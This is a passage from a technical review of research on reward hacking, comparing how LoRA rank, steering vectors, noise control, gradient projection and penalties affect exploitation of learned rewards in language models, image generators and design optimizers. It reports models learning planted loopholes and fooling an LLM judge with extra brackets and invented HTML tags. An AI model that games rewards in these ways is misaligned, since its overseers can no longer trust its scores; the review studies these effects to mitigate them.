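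*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) examined subtler flaws. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, with 13 kinds of flaw such as invented legal authorities and missing steps in an argument. Eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs. For each reward model, the researchers picked three or four kinds of flaw on which it erred especially often, computed a direction for each, and removed these directions from the vector that converts activations into a score. This raised accuracy on the chosen flaws by 21 percentage points.

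In a further test, they split each direction into a part related to general style and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered the preference for good answers by 0.8 points, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points. They conclude that the flaws involve several interacting directions.

The same pattern can arise even if the two parts don't interact, because the test records only which answer scores higher. Suppose a flawed answer gains one point from its style and one from the remainder, while the good answer scores half a point higher on everything else. The flawed answer then leads by 1.5 points. Removing either part cuts its lead to half a point, and removing both puts the good answer ahead by half a point.

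Three or four directions are also very few compared with the thousand or more dimensions of a reward model's activations. Their number reflects how many kinds of flaw the researchers chose to correct. An optimizer would need to exploit only one of these flaws. The researchers tested the reward models on fixed pairs of answers, so they did not measure how easily a trained language model would find them.

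The language model's own activations also contain simple directions related to exploitation. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports directions for shortcut-taking, deception and awareness of being evaluated. Directions computed from 60 pairs of sentences correctly classified all 20 further pairs for each concept. A small control might be able to use such a direction to make shortcuts more common, but classifying sentences is a different task from changing a model's behavior.

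Learning one exploit may also affect a model's behavior on other tasks. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that tuning on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment. A steering vector might be prone to this because it applies the same change to every prompt and can't easily confine an exploit to one kind of question.

### Rank sweeps and sudden collapse

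One rank sweep seems at first to offer strong evidence for training fewer parameters. *Structure Over Scale* gives these results for Qwen3-8B on difficult math problems:

| Trained parameters | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| Rank 4 | 10.9 million | 79.3% |
| Rank 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
| Rank 16 | 43.6 million | 76.2% |
| Rank 32 | 87.2 million | 77.3% |
| Rank 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
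| Rank 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| Rank 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |
| All weights | about 8 billion | 77.3% |

The collapse at rank 128 was a training failure. The reward came from correct answers, with small penalties for malformed output, so a model with 4.7 percent accuracy earned very little reward. A model exploiting the reward would have earned a high reward while giving poor answers. Full fine-tuning, which has over ten times as many free parameters as rank 256, did not collapse.

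The rank at which training failed also changed with the batch size, which is the number of answers used for each update. Rank 64 reached 73.1 percent accuracy with 64 answers per update, but only 8.7 percent with 128 answers. Each run made a single pass through the problems, so larger batches meant fewer updates. Having fewer updates can't fully explain the failure, since rank 8 still reached 64.0 percent with the larger batch.

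Thinking Machines trained the same base model at rank 128 and found no collapse. The company tuned the learning rate for each rank, while the runs in *Structure Over Scale* all used the same learning rate and differed in several other settings. The collapse therefore seems to come from the combination of rank and training settings.

The differences below rank 128 are small enough to be due to chance. Three full fine-tuning runs with different random seeds averaged 73.2 percent with a spread of about 7.6 points, more than the difference between rank 1 and rank 64.

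Rank also overstates how many directions the optimizer uses. *Structure Over Scale* measures this with the effective rank of the trained update. If $p_j$ is the share of the update's squared strength that lies in direction $j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\right)$$

An update with four equally strong directions has an effective rank of 4, and adding many very weak directions barely changes that number. The average effective rank was 4.7 for rank 8, 13.8 for rank 64 and 18.0 for rank 256. Rank 256 has 32 times as many parameters as rank 8, but its average effective rank was less than four times as high.

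*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) compared ranks 8, 16 and 32 and also found that rank made no noticeable difference to a learned misbehavior.

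## Image-generator experiments with one reward and several kinds of control

The smallest language-model controls were trained only on correct answers. Researchers have trained image generators with similarly restricted controls against reward models learned from people's choices, and many of the side effects are visible in the images.

A diffusion model starts from random noise. At each step, a neural network uses the text prompt and the current noisy image to estimate how to make the image slightly cleaner, and the sampler moves the image a little in that direction. The picture is finished after 25 to 50 steps, or after one to four in distilled models, which developers train to imitate a slower model. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. A control can change the starting noise, add vectors to the network's activations, or change its weights.

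PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are neural networks trained on people's judgments of generated pictures. An optimizer can calculate how each pixel affects such a score and trace that effect back through the generator to the control. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used this method to raise an aesthetic score over 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement learning had.

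### Repeated pictures and shifted colors

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA on 45 prompts, each an animal name. The pictures improved at first, then became nearly identical. Training on HPSv2 made pictures more colorful but less like photographs.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, saw similar effects in two versions of Stable Diffusion. Poses and backgrounds varied less, and prompts that asked for a photo produced cartoonish pictures. The tuned models also did worse than the originals on CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt.

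Jena and colleagues prove that unrestricted reward maximization must end in such a collapse. For a given prompt, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb E_p[r] = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of picture $x$. If one picture scores 0.90 and another 0.89, moving probability from the second to the first always raises the average. The best distribution therefore puts all its probability on the top-scoring picture, however small its lead. Only an exact tie can preserve any variety.

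They conclude that reward hacking comes from maximizing expected reward and not from flaws in the reward model. This is true of the collapse in diversity, but the collapse would also happen if the reward model scored each picture perfectly. Lost diversity is therefore not evidence that the optimizer exploited an error. It is still harmful if people want variety, which a reward model that scores one picture at a time cannot measure.

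A KL penalty removes the incentive for complete collapse. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a reward lead of 0.01 raises a picture's probability relative to its rival's by only about 11 percent. Adding randomness to the reward model does not help. Clark and colleagues tried switching off over 95 percent of the reward model at random during training, but Jena and colleagues point out that the optimizer then maximizes the average over all the random versions. That average is another fixed score with its own highest-scoring picture.

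A small control may be unable to produce the same picture from every starting noise, so the proof does not establish how far its outputs will collapse. In practice, Jena and colleagues found severe losses of diversity even with LoRA. They restored some diversity by multiplying the finished LoRA update by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks the update without removing parameters.

Another method uses the original model for the early sampling steps and gradually switches to the tuned one. For the same reward, this kept more diversity than scaling the LoRA or adding a KL penalty, although the advantage was smaller for models trained on HPSv2. The early steps largely determine a picture's composition, and the later ones add detail. The method restricts when the control acts without changing the number of parameters.

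### Constant vectors in place of a LoRA

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a LoRA's effect a set of constant vectors could reproduce. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which other researchers had tuned by reinforcement learning with a rank-32 LoRA of 18.8 million parameters. Meral and colleagues froze the original model and added vectors to the outputs of its processing blocks, using the same vectors for every prompt and starting noise.

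The sampler runs this network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. The vectors have separate versions for these two passes, and for early and late steps. With 47 block outputs and 1,536 entries in each vector, the total is

$$47 \times 1{,}536 \times 2 \times 2 = 288{,}768$$

or about 0.29 million parameters, 65 times fewer than in the LoRA.

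In their main experiment, Meral and colleagues fitted the vectors to imitate a tuned model's output at each sampling step, without using any reward. Across six tuned image models, including one with all its weights trained, the vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the reward gain. They then trained new vectors directly on the reward, starting from zero. These reached 103.6 percent of the LoRA's gain on PickScore and 104.6 percent on a text-rendering reward, for which a program reads the words in the picture.

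Twenty-five people also compared pictures for 50 prompts. The table shows how often they preferred the steered model's picture, with ties counted as half.

| Vectors | Share of the LoRA's reward gain | Preferred to original model | Preferred to LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, fitted to imitate | 90.8% | 64% | 51% |
| PickScore, trained on reward | 103.6% | 62% | 52% |
| Text, fitted to imitate | 94.4% | 60% | 50% |
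| Text, trained on reward | 104.6% | 65% | 52% |

The question calls for a comparison at equal true gain, and the PickScore vectors trained on the reward come close to providing one. Their proxy gain was within 4 percent of the LoRA's, and people liked the two models' pictures about equally. Cutting the number of parameters by a factor of 65 therefore made no measurable difference to the gap between proxy and true reward. Each comparison rests on about 500 judgments, so the margin of error is at least four percentage points. Participants judged individual pictures, so they could not penalize a model for producing repetitive ones.

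Meral and colleagues measured two side effects of training on PickScore. Color energy is the variance of a picture's color channels, which is low when the colors are dull or uniform. Within-prompt diversity is the average distance between pictures generated from the same prompt, measured by a separate image-recognition network. Both are scaled so that the original model's value is 1.

| Model | PickScore gain | Color energy | Within-prompt diversity |
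|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, trained with KL penalty | 1.560 | 0.550 | 0.517 |
| Vectors imitating it | 1.416 | 0.542 | 0.522 |
| LoRA, trained without KL penalty | 1.693 | 0.379 | 0.456 |
| Vectors imitating it | 1.612 | 0.377 | 0.457 |

The vectors had almost the same side effects as the LoRA they imitated and achieved slightly less reward. With the same number of parameters, imitating the LoRA trained without a KL penalty reduced color much more and diversity somewhat more. A control with few parameters can therefore reproduce both the milder and the more severe side effects.

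However, these vectors learned to copy the tuned models, so it is not surprising that they also copied the side effects. For the vectors trained directly on the reward, Meral and colleagues report reward gains, human preferences and sample pictures, but no measurements of color or diversity, so those vectors might have raised the score in a different way.

The duller colors do not explain most of the PickScore gain. When Meral and colleagues adjusted the original model's pictures to match the tuned model's overall colors and tones, they recovered only 8 percent of that gain.

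### How a constant vector can affect each prompt differently

A constant vector contains no information about the prompt, but the frozen network can turn it into a different change for each picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 represents both the prompt and the picture as tokens, and the picture's tokens use attention to take in information from the text. Let $m$ be the share of attention that one image token gives to the text. If the same vector $\delta$ shifts every text key, which is what the image token compares itself with, the new share $m'$ satisfies

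$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\,e^{q\cdot\delta/\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $q$ is the image token's query and $d_h$ is its length. If the exponential factor is 2, a share of 20 percent rises to 33 percent, and a share of 60 percent rises to 75 percent. The factor itself depends on $q$, so it also varies between prompts and between parts of a picture. In the actual model, a normalization step makes the shifts differ between text tokens as well.

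When Meral and colleagues blocked this route by giving image tokens access only to the original model's text information, the vectors kept 10.5 percent of their PickScore gain. A small shared control can therefore exploit errors that vary between prompts, as long as the frozen network already computes the necessary distinctions. It is less effective at teaching the network something new. For six invented people whose faces a LoRA had learned, constant vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in likeness, while a LoRA the same size as the vectors recovered 81 to 91 percent.

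### How many vectors are enough

Meral and colleagues also fitted smaller sets of vectors to the PickScore model, with these results:

| Control | Parameters | PickScore gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for image tokens only | 36,864 | 1.11 |
| Vectors for image and text tokens | 72,192 | 1.30 |
| The same, separate for each pass | 144,384 | 1.46 |
| The same, separate for early and late steps | 288,768 | 1.47 |
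| Rank-32 LoRA, fitted to imitate | 18.8 million | 1.57 |

Fewer than 40,000 parameters are enough for most of the gain. The gain also depends on how the vectors use their parameters. Another set with 288,768 parameters, which had separate vectors for four stages of sampling but not for the two passes, gained only 1.29. Keeping just the strongest rank-1 part of the original LoRA preserved 43 percent of its gain, even though that part has about twice as many parameters as the full set of vectors.

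The early-step vectors alone gained 1.155 on the PickScore test prompts, compared with 0.244 for the late-step vectors alone. Using the original model for the early steps, as Jena and colleagues did, might therefore remove most of the gain here. Their models may have kept more of their gain because the training used gradients from the last step only.

### Changing the noise or changing the weights

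Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, compared controls in different places using the same reward, a weighted combination of PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward and a CLIP score. They used SANA-Sprint, a distilled generator with 0.6 billion parameters that can make a picture in one step. One control was an ordinary LoRA on the generator's weights. The other was a LoRA on a second copy of the network, which reads the prompt and the starting noise $x_0$ and outputs a change $f(x_0)$ to that noise. The frozen generator $g$ then turns the altered noise into a picture. Training minimizes

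$$\tfrac12\|f(x_0)\|^2 - r\big(g(x_0+f(x_0))\big)$$

The first term approximates the KL divergence between the altered noise and ordinary noise. Passing both through the same generator cannot increase this divergence, so limiting it also limits how far the distribution of generated images can shift.

The approximation is less reliable than this reasoning suggests, because its error can be as large as $m(-\ln(1-L)-L)$, where $m$ is the number of noise values and $L$, which must be below 1, limits how sharply $f$ responds to a change in its input. With 10,000 noise values and $L=0.1$, this is about 54 nats. Eyring and colleagues rely on starting with no change to the noise and penalizing large changes, and do not enforce a limit on $L$.

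The experiments measured results on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. The original model scores 0.70.

| LoRA rank | Noise control | Direct fine-tuning of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Direct fine-tuning made the model worse at every rank, and the smallest LoRA did the most damage. Images from direct fine-tuning had conspicuous artifacts, which Eyring and colleagues say contributed greatly to the higher reward scores. For noise control, lowering the rank to 8 removed the benefit.

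This is evidence against relying on low rank, but it does not show that low rank increases exploitation. Eyring and colleagues give no reward scores for the individual ranks, so we can't compare the gaps at equal true gain. Their published training settings are for rank 128, and a learning rate that suits rank 128 may not suit rank 8.

Other ways of using the same reward scored even higher on GenEval. Choosing the best of 50 pictures scored 0.79. Optimizing the starting noise separately for each picture, while keeping it close to ordinary noise, scored 0.81. This second method got the highest score even though it can adjust every noise value for every picture, which gives it far more freedom over a single picture than a LoRA shared by all prompts.

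### Separating the place of a control from its size

Unlike direct fine-tuning, noise control leaves the generator frozen and penalizes moving away from ordinary noise. Eyring and colleagues fine-tuned the generator's weights without a KL penalty because they could not calculate one for a one-step generator. They report no noise-control run without its penalty, so either difference could explain noise control's better results.

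An experiment with a deliberately crude reward has the same limitation. The reward was a picture's red intensity minus the average of its green and blue intensities. Direct fine-tuning and noise control both used rank-128 LoRA with the same number of parameters. Direct fine-tuning at the normal learning rate soon produced solid red images, so Eyring and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth. Even then, as redness increased, picture quality measured by ImageReward fell much further with direct fine-tuning than with noise control. This difference could come from where the control was applied or from its penalty, but not from parameter count.

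Even a frozen generator could still produce bad pictures if there is no penalty, because an optimizer could choose noise values far outside the range on which the generator was trained. Weight changes can also be limited without calculating KL, for example with the LoRA scaling that Jena and colleagues studied. Running noise control without a penalty, and direct fine-tuning with the LoRA scaled down after training, would help separate the effects.

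Noise control also had its own side effect, raising the average similarity between pictures of the same prompt from 0.780 to 0.825. If diversity is measured as one minus similarity, it fell by about a fifth. This is a smaller loss than in Meral and colleagues' PickScore models, although the generators and the measures differ.

### Sharp peaks in the reward

Another approach changes the reward and leaves the control alone. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, suggest that exploitation is worst where tiny changes to a picture cause large changes in its score. They measure this sharpness as

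$$S = \mathbb E\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

which is the average drop in score when an adversary may change each picture by a distance of up to $\rho$. For small $\rho$, it is about $\rho$ times the length of the reward's gradient.

While Stable Diffusion 1.5 was being trained on HPSv2, sharpness correlated negatively with two other preference scores, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). Sharpness and quality can both change steadily over a training run, so these correlations alone don't show that one causes the other.

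Kim and Sim's intervention provides better evidence. They trained models on the lowest score near each picture, which flattens narrow peaks in the reward, and applied a similar worst-case test to the models' parameters. The table gives results on one set of prompts for two existing training methods, AlignProp and ReFL, both of which optimize HPSv2.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
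|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

With ordinary AlignProp, HPSv2.1 rose while PickScore fell, a sign of exploitation. With the flattened reward, all three scores rose, and HPSv2.1 rose far more than it had with ordinary AlignProp. Flattening therefore did not work simply by weakening the optimization. The training method mattered even more, since ordinary ReFL beat flattened AlignProp on every score. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, flattening helped much less.

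Flattening should help most with errors that change abruptly from one picture to a similar one. A broad bias can survive it. The redness reward, for example, is a weighted sum of pixel values, $r(x)=c\cdot x$, so the lowest score within a distance $\rho$ is

$$c\cdot x-\rho\|c\|$$

This subtracts the same amount from every picture and leaves the incentive to add red unchanged. Flattening the reward around the model's parameters might still help, because pictures do not depend linearly on the parameters.

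### What automatic image scores can show

Most of these comparisons use one automatic score to check another. If the optimized score rises while a separate preference score falls, the optimizer has probably exploited an error in at least one of them. A rise in both is weaker evidence of improvement, because the two scores may share a bias. HPSv2.1 and PickScore, for example, use the same kind of CLIP network and were both trained on people's choices between generated pictures. Jena and colleagues note that such reward models predict at most 65 to 70 percent of people's choices on new data. Some of the remaining error presumably reflects disagreement between people.

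GenEval and text-reading programs depend less on taste, but they check only part of what people want. A model could get a perfect score on GenEval while producing ugly textures or drawing the same correct picture from every starting noise.

Diversity measures have the opposite problem, since they do not check whether the variety is worth having. Some also treat any difference from the original model as a loss. Jena and colleagues propose comparing only how widely the pictures' features spread:

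$$\sum_i(\lambda_i-\lambda'_i)^2$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda'_i$ are the variances of the two models' features along their main directions, sorted by size. A style change that shifts every picture equally leaves this distance at zero. But random artifacts could add spread and offset a loss of useful variety.

Human studies can measure true reward more directly if participants can see the qualities that matter. Kim and Sim had 17 evaluators, which they say is too few for firm conclusions. Jena and colleagues collected over 1,500 votes from 36 people and showed them nine pictures from each model at once, so they could see whether a model's pictures were repetitive.

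## Experiments that confine learning to chosen directions

The linear model of systematic error suggested that restricting training to a few well-chosen directions could remove most exploitation if developers had outside evidence about which directions to trust. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took this evidence from a short period of clean training and used it to restrict how a language model could change afterwards.

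### Trusted directions from clean training

Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, starts with a small number of supervised training steps on clean data. These steps change each weight matrix by some amount $\Delta W$. The method applies singular value decomposition to $\Delta W$, as LoRA-XS does to the frozen weights, and keeps the $K$ output directions with the greatest strengths $\sigma_i$ as the columns of a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning, it then replaces every gradient $G$ with

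$$G' = U\Lambda U^\top G, \qquad \Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K), \qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Here $U^\top G$ measures how much of the gradient lies along each trusted direction, $\Lambda$ scales each part by that direction's share of the total strength, and $U$ turns the result back into an update of the same shape as the gradient. The method discards the rest of the gradient.

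Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open three-billion-parameter model, using 24,379 math problems. The prompts contained a planted loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They measured the true reward by testing the model without the loophole. For comparison, they trained the model with gradient regularization (described below) and with sharpness-aware minimization, a related method that favors weights where small changes make little difference.

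| Training | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, $K=1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, $K=5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, $K=10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the proxy reward rose to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps as the model learned the loophole. With $K=5$ and $K=10$, the model did not exploit the loophole until about step 200. With $K=1$, it still had not done so after 400 steps.

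The test set had only 1,498 problems, so the differences between the three values of $K$ after two epochs are too small to rank them. If the published batch size is the number of sampled answers, as is common in training software, two epochs take about 190 steps. The last column would then show results for the models trained with $K=5$ and $K=10$ shortly before they began to exploit the loophole.

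### What else the projection changes

The trusted directions contain information about the true task, because they come from clean training on it. The experiment supports choosing directions this way, but it doesn't show that having fewer of them helps.

Training in a random subspace with the same $K$ would help separate the two explanations, but Deng and colleagues report no such test. In the linear model, random directions only slow training, so a longer run or a higher learning rate would bring the exploitation back. If random directions protected the model as well as trusted ones, the number of directions would explain more of the protection. Another useful test would keep the same $K$ but take the directions from a run that had already learned the loophole. The model should then exploit it quickly.

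Even $K=1$ leaves many parameters free, because the method restricts only the output side of each matrix. The update has the form

$$W' = W + uz^\top$$

where $u$ is the fixed output direction and $z$ has one free number for each of the matrix's inputs. If the method covers all seven weight matrices in each of the model's 36 layers, $K=1$ leaves about 840,000 free parameters and $K=10$ about 8.4 million. Rank-1 LoRA on the same matrices would have about 1.9 million. The $K=1$ control is therefore far larger than the 13 parameters that were enough to improve a model's mathematics.

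The weights $\alpha_i$ also shrink the gradient. They add up to 1, so if ten directions are equally strong, the gradient's component along each is scaled to a tenth. This may have delayed exploitation for $K=5$ and $K=10$. It can't explain the longer delay for $K=1$, because the single weight there is 1, although the projection still removes most of a typical gradient.

How much a smaller gradient slows training depends on the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by its recent typical size, which cancels a uniform shrinkage. This division would also move the update partly out of the trusted subspace. With $K=1$, Adam would in effect replace each entry of $u$ with its sign. If those entries are normally distributed, the resulting direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the trusted one.

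The restricted models' highest true rewards at least matched that of ordinary training, so the models were not simply too weak to learn. However, some of that reward may have come from the clean training itself. A developer with a loophole-free test could also use it to stop ordinary training at its peak true reward of 0.505. The best projected run scored only about 0.04 higher than that.

Deng and colleagues also suggest why the method works. They compared the strongest output direction of the weight change after 20 steps with that after 80. In a run without exploitation, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.8. In a run with exploitation, it averaged about 0.2 lower and fell below 0.1 in some layers. They conclude that exploitation arises when training drifts away from a stable direction. But the model learned the loophole under ordinary training between steps 20 and 80, so the change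 in direction could simply result from learning something new.

### Penalizing changes to how the model reads the prompt

Developers can also restrict the direction of training without removing parameters. A language model predicts each next token of a prompt as it processes it, but reinforcement learning normally doesn't use these predictions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, presented at ICML in 2026, adds a KL penalty for changing them. The penalty applies only to prompt tokens, so training can still change the model's answers.

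On three tasks with exploitable rewards, this penalty kept the exploitation rate below 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent under ordinary training. Accuracy on the true task stayed the same or improved. Every weight remained trainable, so the result can't be due to a smaller parameter count.

For a small weight change $\delta$, the penalty is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\delta$$

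where $F$ measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the model's predictions on prompts. Directions that change these predictions are expensive, and directions that leave them alone cost nothing. The penalty therefore works as a gradual version of choosing directions. An ordinary KL penalty has the same form, but its $F$ comes from the model's answers.

Two further experiments suggest that how a model represents the prompt affects exploitation. Adding steering vectors at prompt tokens instead of answer tokens gave better combinations of low exploitation and high accuracy. Copying prompt activations from one model into another could transfer exploitation or reduce it.

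The penalty might miss exploits that don't depend on reading the prompt differently. The model in the earlier example lengthens its answers by lowering the score of the end-of-answer token. That token already has almost no chance of appearing in the middle of a prompt, so lowering its score would barely change the predictions there. The penalty would be close to zero even as the answers grew ten times longer.

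### Gradient regularization

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead penalize steepness. If $J(\phi)$ is the average proxy reward of a model with weights $\phi$, they maximize

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the slope of the second term exactly would be expensive. They approximate it by taking a small trial step along the gradient, measuring the gradient again and using the difference. In one set of math experiments, this raised the time for a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

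The argument is that a true reward should change gradually between answers with similar meanings. If two such answers get very different proxy rewards, some of the difference must be error. When small weight changes barely affect the proxy reward, the model should produce fewer of these pairs. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it does not directly cover language models, which choose among separate tokens.

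They tested the method on grade-school math problems with two kinds of reward. One used fixed rules to check the answer and its format. The other was a score from 1 to 5 assigned by a small language model that had access to the correct answer. The table shows true accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Training | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
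| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the models learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularization worked better than a KL penalty in all four cases, even though it doesn't limit how far the model moves from its starting point. It also did better with learned reward models. For a three-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference answers was 44 percent without a penalty, 53 percent with a KL penalty and 59 percent with gradient regularization.

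The same method failed on Deng and colleagues' planted loophole, where the true reward fell to zero by the end of the second epoch. Ackermann and colleagues had warned that their method could favor a wrong solution if the proxy reward was flat around it. A loophole that works on every prompt may create such a solution, because the model can still use the loophole after small changes to its weights. Poor tuning could also explain the failure. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength, but Deng and colleagues don't describe doing so.

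### Designing objects with a learned score

Engineers face a similar problem when they use a learned score to design molecules, proteins or robots. In offline design optimization, they train a neural network on a fixed set of past designs with measured scores, then search for the new design with the highest predicted score. The prediction is the proxy reward, and a later measurement or simulation gives the true reward. The steering control is the set of numbers that describes the design.

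This search needs more than good average accuracy. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) review proofs that some families of functions are easy to learn on average and easy to minimize when known, but impossible to minimize reliably from a practical number of samples. For one family with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee getting much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples reveal the function's value almost everywhere except near the minimum. Qian and colleagues prove that for several standard search methods, accuracy along the optimizer's path is sufficient.

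Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the score model to avoid overestimates along that path. They start from known designs and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current score model, which leads to designs it may overrate. They then train the score model $\hat f$ to minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\big(\mathbb E_{\mu}[\hat f(x)]-\mathbb E_{D}[\hat f(x)]\big)$$

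Here $D$ is the set of known designs $x$ with measured results $y$, and $\mu$ is the set of designs found by gradient ascent. The first term fits the measurements. The second lowers the predicted scores of the designs in $\mu$ and raises those of the known designs, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it does so. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training corrected the score.

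This method left every design variable free and had an average normalized true score of 0.985 on seven tasks, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary score model. The number of variables was also a poor predictor of exploitation in the results for ordinary gradient ascent. The table gives the best true score among 128 proposed designs, averaged over eight trials.

| Design | Free variables | Best known design | Gradient ascent |
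|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a four-legged robot (D'Kitty) | 56 | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Body of a second walking robot (Ant) | 60 | 0.565 | 0.293 |
| Superconducting material | 86 | 0.399 | 0.518 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 5,126 | 1.0 | 1.035 |

Gradient ascent did much worse than the best known design on a task with 60 variables but slightly better on one with 5,126, although the controller results varied widely between trials. For the superconductors, another learned model was used in place of real measurements. The tasks also differ in their data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

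Tuning also matters here. *Design-Bench* (2022), the benchmark that supplied these tasks, reports that ordinary gradient ascent was competitive with more complex methods on four of eight tasks when it used rescaled data and a step size adjusted to the number of variables.

### Searching a learned latent space

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses each design into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into a design. The optimizer then adjusts the code instead of the design, which gives it fewer variables and keeps its proposals closer to known designs. Noise control in image generators similarly changes the input to a frozen generator.

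In *CHORD*, Cadena and Merlo (2026) compared two ways to search for designs of stellarators, fusion devices that confine hot plasma with twisted magnetic fields. One searched over a design's 81 original variables, and the other over its 16-variable latent code. Both used the same score model and optimizer, CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples designs and shifts its search toward the best ones. They checked 50 proposals from each search with a physics simulator. All 50 from the latent search passed, and none from the search over the original variables did.

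The rejected designs lay far from the training data, where the score model gave unusually favorable predictions. However, the two searches had different starting points and step sizes. Other methods that searched the original 81 variables had up to 88 percent of their proposals accepted, so the larger number of variables did not guarantee failure.

Cadena and Merlo also gave the autoencoder extra information by training it only on designs that met the physical constraints. They added a penalty for predicted violations at points between those designs. With another method of searching a 16-variable latent space, all 50 designs were acceptable. Removing the penalty reduced that number to 20, and keeping the penalty but removing a safety margin on the requested properties reduced it to 3. The number of latent variables was the same in each case, so it did not provide the protection by itself.

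In an experiment with simulated orange peeling, searching fewer variables sometimes increased exploitation. Ramlal, Chen and Zelek (2026), in *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Material Estimation in Food Fracture Simulation*, looked for material properties that would reproduce a given way of peeling. They searched either the nine original properties or one of two four-variable latent spaces. A neural network predicted how closely each proposal would match the target, and a slow but deterministic simulator gave the true match. On both scores, 1 is a perfect match.

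| Search | Variables | Predicted score | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, original properties | 9 | 0.922 | 0.781 | 0.141 |
| CMA-ES, flow latent space | 4 | 0.878 | 0.552 | 0.327 |
| CMA-ES, variational latent space | 4 | 0.498 | 0.028 | 0.470 |
| Trained policy, original properties | 9 | 0.531 | 0.523 | 0.008 |
| Trained policy, flow latent space | 4 | 0.654 | 0.642 | 0.012 |
| Trained policy, variational latent space | 4 | 0.510 | 0.485 | 0.025 |

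The flow and variational latent spaces come from two kinds of autoencoder. With CMA-ES, both had larger gaps and lower true scores than the original nine variables, even though they have fewer variables. This is strong evidence that using fewer variables does not always reduce exploitation. With the trained policy, all the gaps were small, and the flow latent space had the highest true score.

The type of search affected the gap much more than the number of variables did. CMA-ES ran a separate search of 5,000 evaluations for each target, so it could exploit an error that affected only one target. The policy was a single neural network that used only eight evaluations per target. It had to apply the same learned rule to every target, much as a steering vector has to work for every prompt.

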